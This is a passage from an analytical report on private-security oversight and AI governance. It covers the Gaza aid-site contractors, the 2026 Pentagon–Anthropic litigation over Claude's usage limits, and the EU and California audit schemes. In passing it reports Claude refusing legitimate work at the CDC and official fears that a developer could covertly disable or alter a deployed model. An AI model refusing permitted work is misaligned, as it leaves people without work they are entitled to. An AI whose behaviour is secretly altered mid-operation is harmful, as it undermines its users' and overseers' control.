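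Safe Reach Solutions answered that nobody had been seriously injured and that guards had fired live rounds away from civilians, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* (2025). UG Solutions said it checked recruits' references and backgrounds and tested their weapons proficiency (Euronews, 2025). The foundation's representative blamed people with a "vested interest" in its failure, according to The National's *US contractors guarding Gaza aid sites admit to firing live ammunition* (2025). UG Solutions later denied that its guards had fired at people seeking aid but admitted that they had fired warning shots to disperse crowds, according to The New Arab's *Islamophobic US biker gang running security at Gaza aid sites*.

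Both companies accept that guards fired near crowds, so the remaining dispute is over where the guards aimed and whether they hit anyone. The obvious evidence would be the incident reports that the Code requires, but a company outside the Code has to write them only if its client or the law requires them.

BBC News' *Anti-Islamic US biker gang members run security at deadly Gaza aid sites* identified ten members of the Infidels Motorcycle Club, an American gang with a history of hostility to Islam, working for UG Solutions in Gaza, seven of them in senior posts. Thakker (2025), in *Contractor Leading Security for Gaza 'Aid' Sites Part of Infidels Biker Group*, reported that one leader had been barred from US government contracts. The Code's vetting rules might not have kept the bikers out, because they cover a person's criminal and employment record, and a member of such a club can have a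 clean one.

Most of the people who died seeking food were not killed by the contractors. In July 2025 the United Nations said that Israeli forces had killed more than 1,000 Palestinians trying to get food since the foundation began work, Middle East Eye reported. Human Rights Watch (2025) also attributed the shootings to Israeli forces, but held the contractors partly responsible for setting up a "flawed, militarized aid distribution system". Airwars' *U.S. Security Contractors*, a record of civilian casualties, lists two incidents that involved the American guards. In one, on 16 July, at least 24 civilians, including six children, died in a stampede at the foundation's Morag site. As at the North Mara mine, a code for private guards would have covered only part of the security arrangements that put people in danger.

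### What the Association and the United States could do

There is no clear evidence that either company belonged to the Association. The "SRS" that praises membership on the Association's home page is a different company, Scandinavian Risk Solutions of Sweden. ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) does not mention the foundation or its contractors, although it covers the year to the end of October 2025, which includes the whole period when the sites were busiest.

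If the companies were outside the Association, it had almost no power over them. According to the ICoCA home page, its complaint form is for complaints against "a Member Company or Affiliate". The Association described its oversight in the same terms in written evidence to the British Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee (ICoCA). If they were outside, a wounded Palestinian could not have used the complaints process, and the Association could not have threatened the companies with loss of membership.

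Membership in the Association would have helped most before anyone went to Gaza, if an auditor had looked at UG Solutions' hiring and its rules on opening fire. It would have helped less once the sites were open. The Association would normally have referred a complainant to the company's own grievance procedure. Its staff could have asked to visit, but Israel was keeping even foreign journalists out of Gaza. The Association had taken months to reach North Mara, and the foundation's sites operated for less than five months before the October 2025 ceasefire.

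The United States had much better options. It had a director on ICoCA's board, and ICoCA lists the US government among the buyers that require or prefer its members. In Gaza, however, the US government was funding a foundation that hired guards through a contractor, so the clause in US defence contracts did not apply. It could have made certified guards a condition of its $30 million in funding, but there is no sign that it did.

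The Montreux Document also fits this case poorly. It assigns its most detailed checks to the state that hires a company, but here the formal client was a private foundation. Israel, which controlled access to Gaza, had approved the scheme, which left the United States, as the home state, free to ignore the document's good practices. PNGO (2025), a network of Palestinian organisations, concluded that the foundation's model contradicted the document, and criticised its use of security companies without transparency or accountability. The criticism fits the document's purpose, but American officials could have replied that few of its practices dealt with a client like this one.

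Victims can turn only to the courts. A June 2025 letter published by the International Commission of Jurists (2025) warned the foundation and both companies that they and their officers risked criminal and civil liability if they continued. TRIAL International, the Association's partner in its litigation project, urged the Swiss authorities to investigate the foundation, which had a base in Geneva. According to MINA, the Swiss supervisor of foundations replied that it could not assess compliance until operations formally began.

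American criminal law may not reach far either. Prosecutors won convictions against Blackwater's guards under an act that covers federal contractors whose work supports a Defense Department mission, but the guards in Gaza worked for a foundation's subcontractor. The federal war crimes statute applies to US citizens abroad, but prosecutors would have to prove a crime as serious as the deliberate killing of civilians.

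UG Solutions stayed in business after the allegations. It hired the lobbying firm Ballard Partners to help it learn how US officials saw the role of private security in post-war Gaza (The Intercept, 2025). The foundation shut down after the ceasefire, and by 2026 UG Solutions was advertising for Arabic-speaking contractors with combat experience (Arab News, *US firm involved in defunct Gaza aid scheme recruits new officers*). In February 2026 it was in talks about a new role in Gaza, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The company's spokesperson said that its guards had secured only the sites and their immediate perimeter and had no control over the Israeli military. The head of the Palestinian NGO network said that the foundation and its backers were not welcome to return, but Palestinians were not the company's customers, and its possible customers were evidently still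 willing to talk to it.

### Who joins a voluntary scheme

A company that joins the Association must pay dues, undergo an audit and open itself to complaints. Companies that expect complaints have the most reason to avoid that exposure, and the main benefit, access to tenders, depends on having customers who ask for the certificate. A voluntary scheme therefore tends to attract mainly companies that already behave fairly well or have demanding customers. This helps explain why so few of the Code's early signatories joined once membership meant supervision.

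Most complaints made by the end of 2023 were not against member companies, so the process was not built to handle them. AI usage policies have a similar gap when a developer lets anyone download a model, because users no longer depend on the developer for access.

Selection also makes the Association's record harder to interpret. If members receive few complaints, certification may have improved them, or they may have been careful to begin with. A scheme that only identified the careful companies would still help a buyer who had to choose quickly, but it would help people living near careless companies only if enough buyers stopped hiring those companies.

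Iraq is the best evidence that companies' willingness to join can change. Companies there had as much reason as any to avoid scrutiny, yet most of the larger ones have joined, probably because clients ask for the certificate in tenders. One Iraqi company, Sentinel, credits the Association with helping it adopt stronger company-wide policies. That testimonial comes from the Association's home page and proves little about guards' conduct, but it describes the kind of change one would hope to see in companies that joined for business reasons.

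So whether a company joins the scheme depends at least as much on its customers as on its character. Reluctant companies join when buyers insist. This makes Iraq a better place than most to test whether certification changes conduct, since members there include many companies that might never have volunteered. But buyer pressure worked in Iraq because buyers cared how guards' conduct reflected on them and could choose among several bidders. Moscow did not care, and the Gaza foundation was too close to its contractor to look for another. No buyer's condition would have worked on Wagner, but a condition in an American grant might have been enough to bring the guards in Gaza under the Code.

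A company's home state can require it by law to meet standards that its customers don't ask for. The Swiss duty to join the Code applies whoever the client is. A similar American law would have applied to UG Solutions before it sent anyone to Gaza. The Association told governments at the UN talks that what works is "effective regulation, backed by voluntary standards and credible oversight" (ICoCA), which puts the law ahead of schemes like its own. But the government must also be willing to enforce the law. Russia had banned mercenaries outright, yet it let Wagner recruit on billboards.

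## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

The American contractors in Gaza worked without outside limits because neither their client nor their government demanded any. The US Defense Department does require its security companies to follow an outside standard. But in 2026, when Anthropic insisted on two limits on the military's use of Claude, the department demanded that the company drop them and then shut it out of defence work.

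### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a group of models made for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. This history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which relied mostly on facts that both sides accepted.

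The usage policy for this work was much looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It never allowed "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit explained that autonomous warfare could mean Claude identifying a military target, deciding that the conditions for an attack were met and launching the strike, all on its own.

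Anthropic could not enforce either limit, and Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". The company monitors use and can block outputs on its ordinary service. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor that recorded risk scores, and Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the prompts, so it would probably not have found out if the department had broken the policy. Once a model was running on the department's systems, the company could not change it or switch it off.

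For two years, the limits did not seem to worry anyone in the department. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept an any-lawful-use term, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy prohibits it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

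Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI allowed kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The weapons argument would weaken as models improved, and the surveillance argument would weaken if Congress updated the law, so neither limit had to be permanent.

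On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract to buy AI services. The order extended to all suppliers a term the department had been negotiating with Anthropic.

Michael later described two incidents that had damaged his trust in the company. He said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the department acted against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that anyone at Anthropic had tried to stop it.

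The complaint about the phone call is more serious, because no commander could accept waiting for a supplier's answer in the middle of a fight. Anthropic appears to have offered the call as a way of loosening a limit, but its staff would still have had to decide, during an operation, whether the military could proceed.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product threatens national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic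 as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that some uses were beyond what current technology could do safely, and that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

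### The punishment

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Defense Department would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added a much wider ban, under which no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from buying a Claude subscription for its accountants.

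Hegseth signed the formal written determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. By Lin's account, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The appeals court's opinion dates the order to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The department based its reasoning on a four-page memo that Michael had finished on 2 March, in which he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown as the company insisted on terms stricter than the law and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here", which makes it difficult to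 believe that he expected Anthropic to sabotage military operations.

Within days, other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, obeyed the President and cut off Claude or began to. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was suing over its losses, and a court order in late March limited the damage.

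### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and a supplier must challenge each in a different court. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concerns the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under that law, only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that also heard the Blackwater guards' appeals, can review an exclusion. Anthropic challenged everything else before Lin in San Francisco, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

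| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Other measures in the case | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic | None |
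| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked all the measures before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to temporarily block the exclusion under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

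### Lin's ruling against the government

Lin held in August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. To win, Anthropic had to prove that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute the second point. On the third, Lin relied largely on what officials had written. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo repeatedly cited its public statements as a reason for distrust. Hegseth also announced the punishment publicly before his department had made the findings the law required.

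The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had worked under the two limits for two years and its private negotiations with Anthropic had stayed polite. She also read a sentence in the government's filings as an admission that accepting the terms would not have prevented the designation, since the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter the model regardless of the contract. This is the least convincing part of her reasoning, because Hegseth's ultimatum had clearly offered Anthropic a way to avoid the designation.

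Her reasoning on the 2010 law is stronger. That law allows the department to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Nothing in the law allows the Secretary to forbid contractors' unrelated business with a company or to bar that company from the rest of the government.

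By the time Lin ruled, the government had largely dropped its argument that Anthropic could access a model already in use, and had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was about trust in Anthropic. The 2010 law required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the files did not show which alternatives the department had considered. The government also admitted to procedural errors. Lin found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that nothing urgent had prevented this.

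Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also made clear that the Defense Department remained free to choose another AI vendor.

### The appeals court's ruling for the government

Four weeks later, a D.C. Circuit majority of Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law. They found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the law covered. Katsas, who wrote the opinion, gave three main reasons: Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, these had more than once stopped government users from doing tasks, and the argument over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

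On speech, the majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company. But Katsas and Rao found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. The department had tolerated Anthropic's views throughout 2024 and 2025, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 that called for limits on AI-powered weapons. It acted only when the company finally refused the contract term. Law professor Eugene Volokh quotes this part of the opinion at length in *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (Reason, 2026). The majority gave little weight to Hegseth's insults because the same post also complained that Anthropic had refused access for lawful purposes.

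The majority also rejected the complaint about lack of notice. The 2018 law normally requires an agency to hear the supplier first, but it allows a delay when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. It held that prompt notice and a later chance to contest the decision were enough.

The majority acknowledged that the technology's potential for misuse was as obvious as its power. But its reasoning rested on the view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Voters elect the President, who can dismiss the Secretary, but they have no such control over Amodei.

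Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it violated the First Amendment.

### Why the rulings differ

The difference comes partly from the statutes. Lin had to ask whether Anthropic was an adversary, and it did not look like one, because it had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The 2018 law covers "any person", so the majority needed to find only that the company might "manipulate" the product, not that it was an adversary.

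The main legal question is how broadly to read that word. In the statute it ends a list that includes sabotage, malicious functions and data theft, which suggests that it refers to covert and hostile acts. A developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests and tells its customers so is doing something different. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to other threats. This criticism seems right, because on the majority's reading almost any safeguard that a developer builds into a model could count as manipulation, and every major developer builds some in.

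The judges also focused on different facts. Lin stressed that the limits on weapons and surveillance existed only in the contract, while Katsas and Rao stressed the restrictions inside the model. The best documented cases of Claude refusing work happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. These refusals are evidence that Claude sometimes refuses legitimate work, which a military planner could reasonably worry about. But they are weak evidence about Claude Gov, and they have no clear connection to the two limits in the contract.

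On the First Amendment, both courts may be partly right, because they were judging different measures. The refused contract term explains well enough why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military, or why the President extended the ban to agencies that had no part in the negotiations. Anger at a public refusal explains those two measures better, and only Lin was judging them. The majority's timeline also cannot fully separate speech from business, since Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a contract decision and a public criticism of the government.

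### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, supported the request, as did other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported.

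The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, but a divided panel and a conflicting decision in California also make a rehearing more likely.

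If both rulings stand, the Defense Department can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's ban on all other business with Anthropic. Contractors may not feel protected by this distinction, and a careful one might drop Claude even where the law lets it keep using it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association for computer and communications companies, warned that the appeals ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

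### The other suppliers

ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the punishment. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a message to Anthropic's staff on 27 February, which The Information published and the government later used in court, Amodei called this layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. He had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so his description deserves some skepticism. If the department did agree to a safety layer, it was willing to accept some safeguards, and it objected to a contract that prohibited lawful uses.

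The January instruction covered any contract for AI services, so it also applied to Google and every other supplier. A developer that wanted to keep Anthropic's two prohibitions would have needed an exception that Anthropic could not get. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in the appeals court supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity. Their employers were not parties to the case and did not have to take a side.

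Competition badly weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth told Amodei in February that his other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and OpenAI's deal showed at least one large developer was ready to sign. One company's refusal can keep its own model out of autonomous weapons but cannot stop the military from using another company's. If the leading developers had all held to the same two limits, the department would have had to bargain over them or use weaker models.

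Anthropic kept some leverage because its technology was good. In April it introduced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and gave government partners access to it. On 17 April Amodei had talks with senior White House officials that Anthropic described as productive. According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model, less than two months after the President had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. That leverage will last only as long as Anthropic's models are better than the alternatives, and it has not restored the two limits at the Defense Department.

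### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President, Congress and the voters. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration and the only group to file a brief on the government's side in the appeals court, adds that a supplier that can withhold or place conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no intention of sabotage. A limit that looks clear in an office may also not be clear in the field. For example, someone has to decide whether a drone counts as autonomous if it follows a target by itself after a soldier has selected that target. If Anthropic decides, a private company is interpreting the rules of a military operation without the military's intelligence or any responsibility for the result.

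The argument is stronger when the military uses a product widely. If one ammunition maker refuses an order, the army can buy the same cartridge elsewhere, but if it builds its planning and intelligence systems around one AI model, the developer's conditions affect all of them. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would a piece of hardware. Officials must therefore trust the developer to some extent, which is harder when the developer disapproves of some lawful missions.

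Anthropic's case begins with the right to refuse to sell a product for a purpose the seller considers dangerous. A customer who dislikes the conditions can buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department change suppliers. Anthropic's counsel told the appeals judges that the government could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A developer also knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. The limit on autonomous weapons was partly a warning about such weaknesses, and an engineer who warns that a bridge will not carry tanks is not making military policy.

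The limit on surveillance needs a different defence, because Claude may well be good at surveillance. Anthropic argues that restricting use to what is lawful offers too little protection. An agency might legally obtain the location records, purchases and public posts of millions of people. When analysts could study only a few of them closely, the law did not need to forbid studying them all, but a model could do so in days. Under an any-lawful-use term, the agency that wants to do this would also be the first to decide whether it is legal. If the programme is secret, no court may ever hear an objection, and voters cannot easily hold officials accountable for it.

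Neither argument fully defeats the other. Accountability is a good reason for the department to refuse Anthropic's terms and to keep its contractors from bringing Claude into military systems, but it does not justify destroying the company's unrelated business. The right to refuse is a good reason for Anthropic to withhold Claude from some uses, but it does not entitle the company to the contract or to a say during an operation.

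The weakness in Anthropic's position is that it wrote the limits alone. Governments have accepted suppliers' limits before, in the security companies' Code, but they have a vote on that Code, and most of its strictest rules repeat existing law. Anthropic's surveillance limit went beyond the law, and neither Congress nor the public helped write it, though voters might well have supported it if asked. The department's position has a similar weakness, because Hegseth imposed the any-lawful-use term by memorandum, and Congress had no part in that either.

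### Contract limits against a powerful customer

Long before the department punished anyone, Anthropic had little power to enforce the limits. It could not see how the military used Claude, so it could not detect violations. It could complain about a suspected breach, but the department would have disputed its reading and held most of the evidence. Its only real sanction was to end the contract, and even then it could not have switched off the models already running on military systems. Anthropic has much more control over ordinary customers, who agree to its public usage policy.

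The penalty fell on Anthropic, the supplier. Unlike the State Department with Blackwater, the Defense Department was willing to lose a supplier whose product it praised, probably in part because other developers were ready to replace it. The people the two limits were meant to protect, such as Americans whose data an agency might collect or civilians near an autonomous weapon, had no rights under the contract and no role in the talks. They could learn of the dispute only because it became public, and another company could have dropped the same clauses in a private negotiation without anyone outside knowing.

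The appeals ruling makes it harder for developers to set limits they can enforce. A developer that cannot enforce a contract term could build the restriction into the model, but Katsas and Rao treated built-in restrictions as part of the security risk. As long as their ruling stands, a developer that sells to the Pentagon can either rely on promises it cannot check or adopt technical safeguards that may get it excluded. It could reduce the risk of exclusion by getting the department to approve each safeguard in advance, but it would then be sharing control over the limits with the government.

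Tender conditions brought many security companies into the Association because their customers wanted a standard. In the January memorandum, the Pentagon used the same purchasing power to make AI suppliers give up standards of their own. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* notes that the department could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels but chose a rarely used law instead, so suppliers now risk a much larger penalty than a lost contract.

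Hegseth gave his instruction in a memorandum, which a later Secretary could withdraw just as quickly. A limit in a contract is no more secure, because it lasts only until the customer demands new terms. Unlike the American clause on private security guards, neither Anthropic's limits nor the department's demand for all lawful uses was backed by a statute.

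## AI schemes that already combine public and private authority

Lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington have been working on schemes that give AI developers' promises some legal backing, which Anthropic's two limits lacked, and that involve outside experts or auditors in checking them. The European scheme is in force, California passed a law in September 2026, and Congress has several proposals. Most of these schemes focus on how developers build and test a model, and much less on how customers use it. Meanwhile, the Association has begun to approach technology companies.

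### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe to document the model, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also reduce the risk that their models cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

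The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It came out in July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign get lighter supervision, because the Commission promises to focus on whether they keep to the code, which should mean less paperwork and fewer surprises. They do not get immunity, and under the code's text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

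Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral among the first signatories. Anthropic also signed, xAI accepted only one chapter, and the major Chinese developers did not sign, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code restricts innovation.

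Meta avoided few obligations by refusing to sign the code, because the Act still binds it and it has to prove compliance some other way. A security company that stays out of the Association, however, may never face an outside check. This difference probably explains why the EU signed up most of the leading Western developers within weeks, while the Association needed years of client pressure to reach its present size.

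Companies have more say in running the code than civil society groups do. Signatories set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, so that the code is applied consistently (European Commission). Civil society groups have no role in the code comparable to the four board seats and veto they hold in the Association.

The code's copyright chapter mentions usage policies. According to the law firm Bristows, signatories must ban copyright-infringing uses in their acceptable use policy or terms, and must let copyright holders complain if the signatory breaks the code. The code gives no such right to someone under unlawful surveillance. Developers of open-source models only have to warn users in the documentation because, as the digital rights group COMMUNIA (2025) points out, a free and open-source licence cannot contain such a ban. The commitment on usage policies concerns what the policy prohibits,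 so a developer could write the ban and never cut off a customer for breaking it, although it must also build safeguards against outputs that copy protected training material.

The safety duties cover misuse less directly. A developer whose model could help with a cyberattack must reduce that risk, and monitoring for customers who attempt one is an obvious way to do so. The AI Office could therefore judge how well a developer polices the most serious misuse. These duties would give it no reason to check whether a landlord's staff reviewed Claude's recommendations.

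### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order corrections, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini (2026)). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, whereas the Association's heaviest penalty is expulsion.

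By early December the office had held these powers for four months, and it was still gathering expertise when they began. Its scientific panel of 60 independent experts had only recently met for the first time. The Commission noted that enforcement would depend on national governments giving their own authorities enough resources. The security-company record suggests that this can't be taken for granted.

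The office opened three routes for complaints:

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream provider channel | Firms that build AI systems on someone else's model | The model developer's duties | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Any breach within the office's remit | Yes |
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the office supervises, but not model developers' duties | No |

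Someone outside the industry who suspects that a developer skipped its safety tests has no complaint form to use. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* expressly excludes the articles that contain the testing duties, and the Commission asks complainants using its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to show that they qualify. Whistleblowers have the best terms, since the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them follow their case through a secure inbox without giving a name.

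The public tool still improves on the email address in Anthropic's usage policy, because a public authority receives the complaint and can act on it. It covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and systems built into the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most others. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant after another firm's software, built on Claude, ranks him low. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review such a ranking. The applicant can't yet rely on the Act's rules for high-risk systems of this kind, because the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Once they apply, he will usually have to complain to a national authority, and his complaint will be about a breach of the law, not of Anthropic's policy.

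In a few areas, the Act has written into law rules that developers already set for their customers. Anthropic's policy requires businesses to disclose that a chatbot is AI, and since August the Act has required this whichever model the chatbot runs on. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people who did not consent, and victims need no contract to complain.

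This works only where legislators have made a specific use illegal. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have helped Anthropic against a defence ministry.

### California's verification bodies

In the United States, the proposal closest to the security-company model is the independent verification organisation, a private body that audits AI developers with the state's approval. California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, was the best-known attempt to create one, but the bill lost an incentive during the legislative process.

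Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, private bodies would have certified AI developers. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients to consider whether a certificate could serve as a defence in a lawsuit, which would have given developers a strong reason to seek one even if no customer asked. By January 2026 the bill, which originated with the group Fathom, would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission (California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026)). A later analysis for the California Assembly describes a commission with two levels of standards, a minimum based on existing law and an advanced level for developers that went well beyond it.

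The bill Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 included neither the commission nor the legal defence. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor qualifies as a verification body and how it can lose that status, for example through a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each verification body proposes its own metrics and methods and reports on them every year. Developers may pay the verification bodies, but the fee can't depend on the result.

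Developers do not have to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That is probably the main incentive left for developers to get audited, and its value is uncertain until a court shows how much weight it gives an audit. The law sets no penalty for failing an audit and gives the public no way to complain. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity (CIO Dive).

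California has in effect built the equivalent of UKAS, which checks the bodies that certify security companies. It does not yet have published standards to certify against or customers who require them, as those bodies did. State purchasing could create that demand, and SB 813 doesn't prevent a future contract or law from requiring an audit.

The final text leaves some room for checking usage policies. It defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. This resembles a management-system audit, and it could cover how a developer handles reports of misuse if state law required the developer to handle them. A verifier could also offer a wider check, but few developers seem likely to ask for one unless a buyer or the law requires it.

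### Anthropic's draft bill

The main AI safety bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make audits compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, after circulating a discussion draft in June called the Great American AI Act. That draft combined public reporting, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations with a three-year block on state laws regulating AI model development (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, would oversee the system with $300 million over three years, after which the auditing duty would lapse unless Congress renewed it (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*).

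Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the proposal the best federal framework proposed so far, but net-negative as written because it overrode so many state laws. Illinois's legislature, for example, had just passed SB 315, which also requires independent audits (IAPP).

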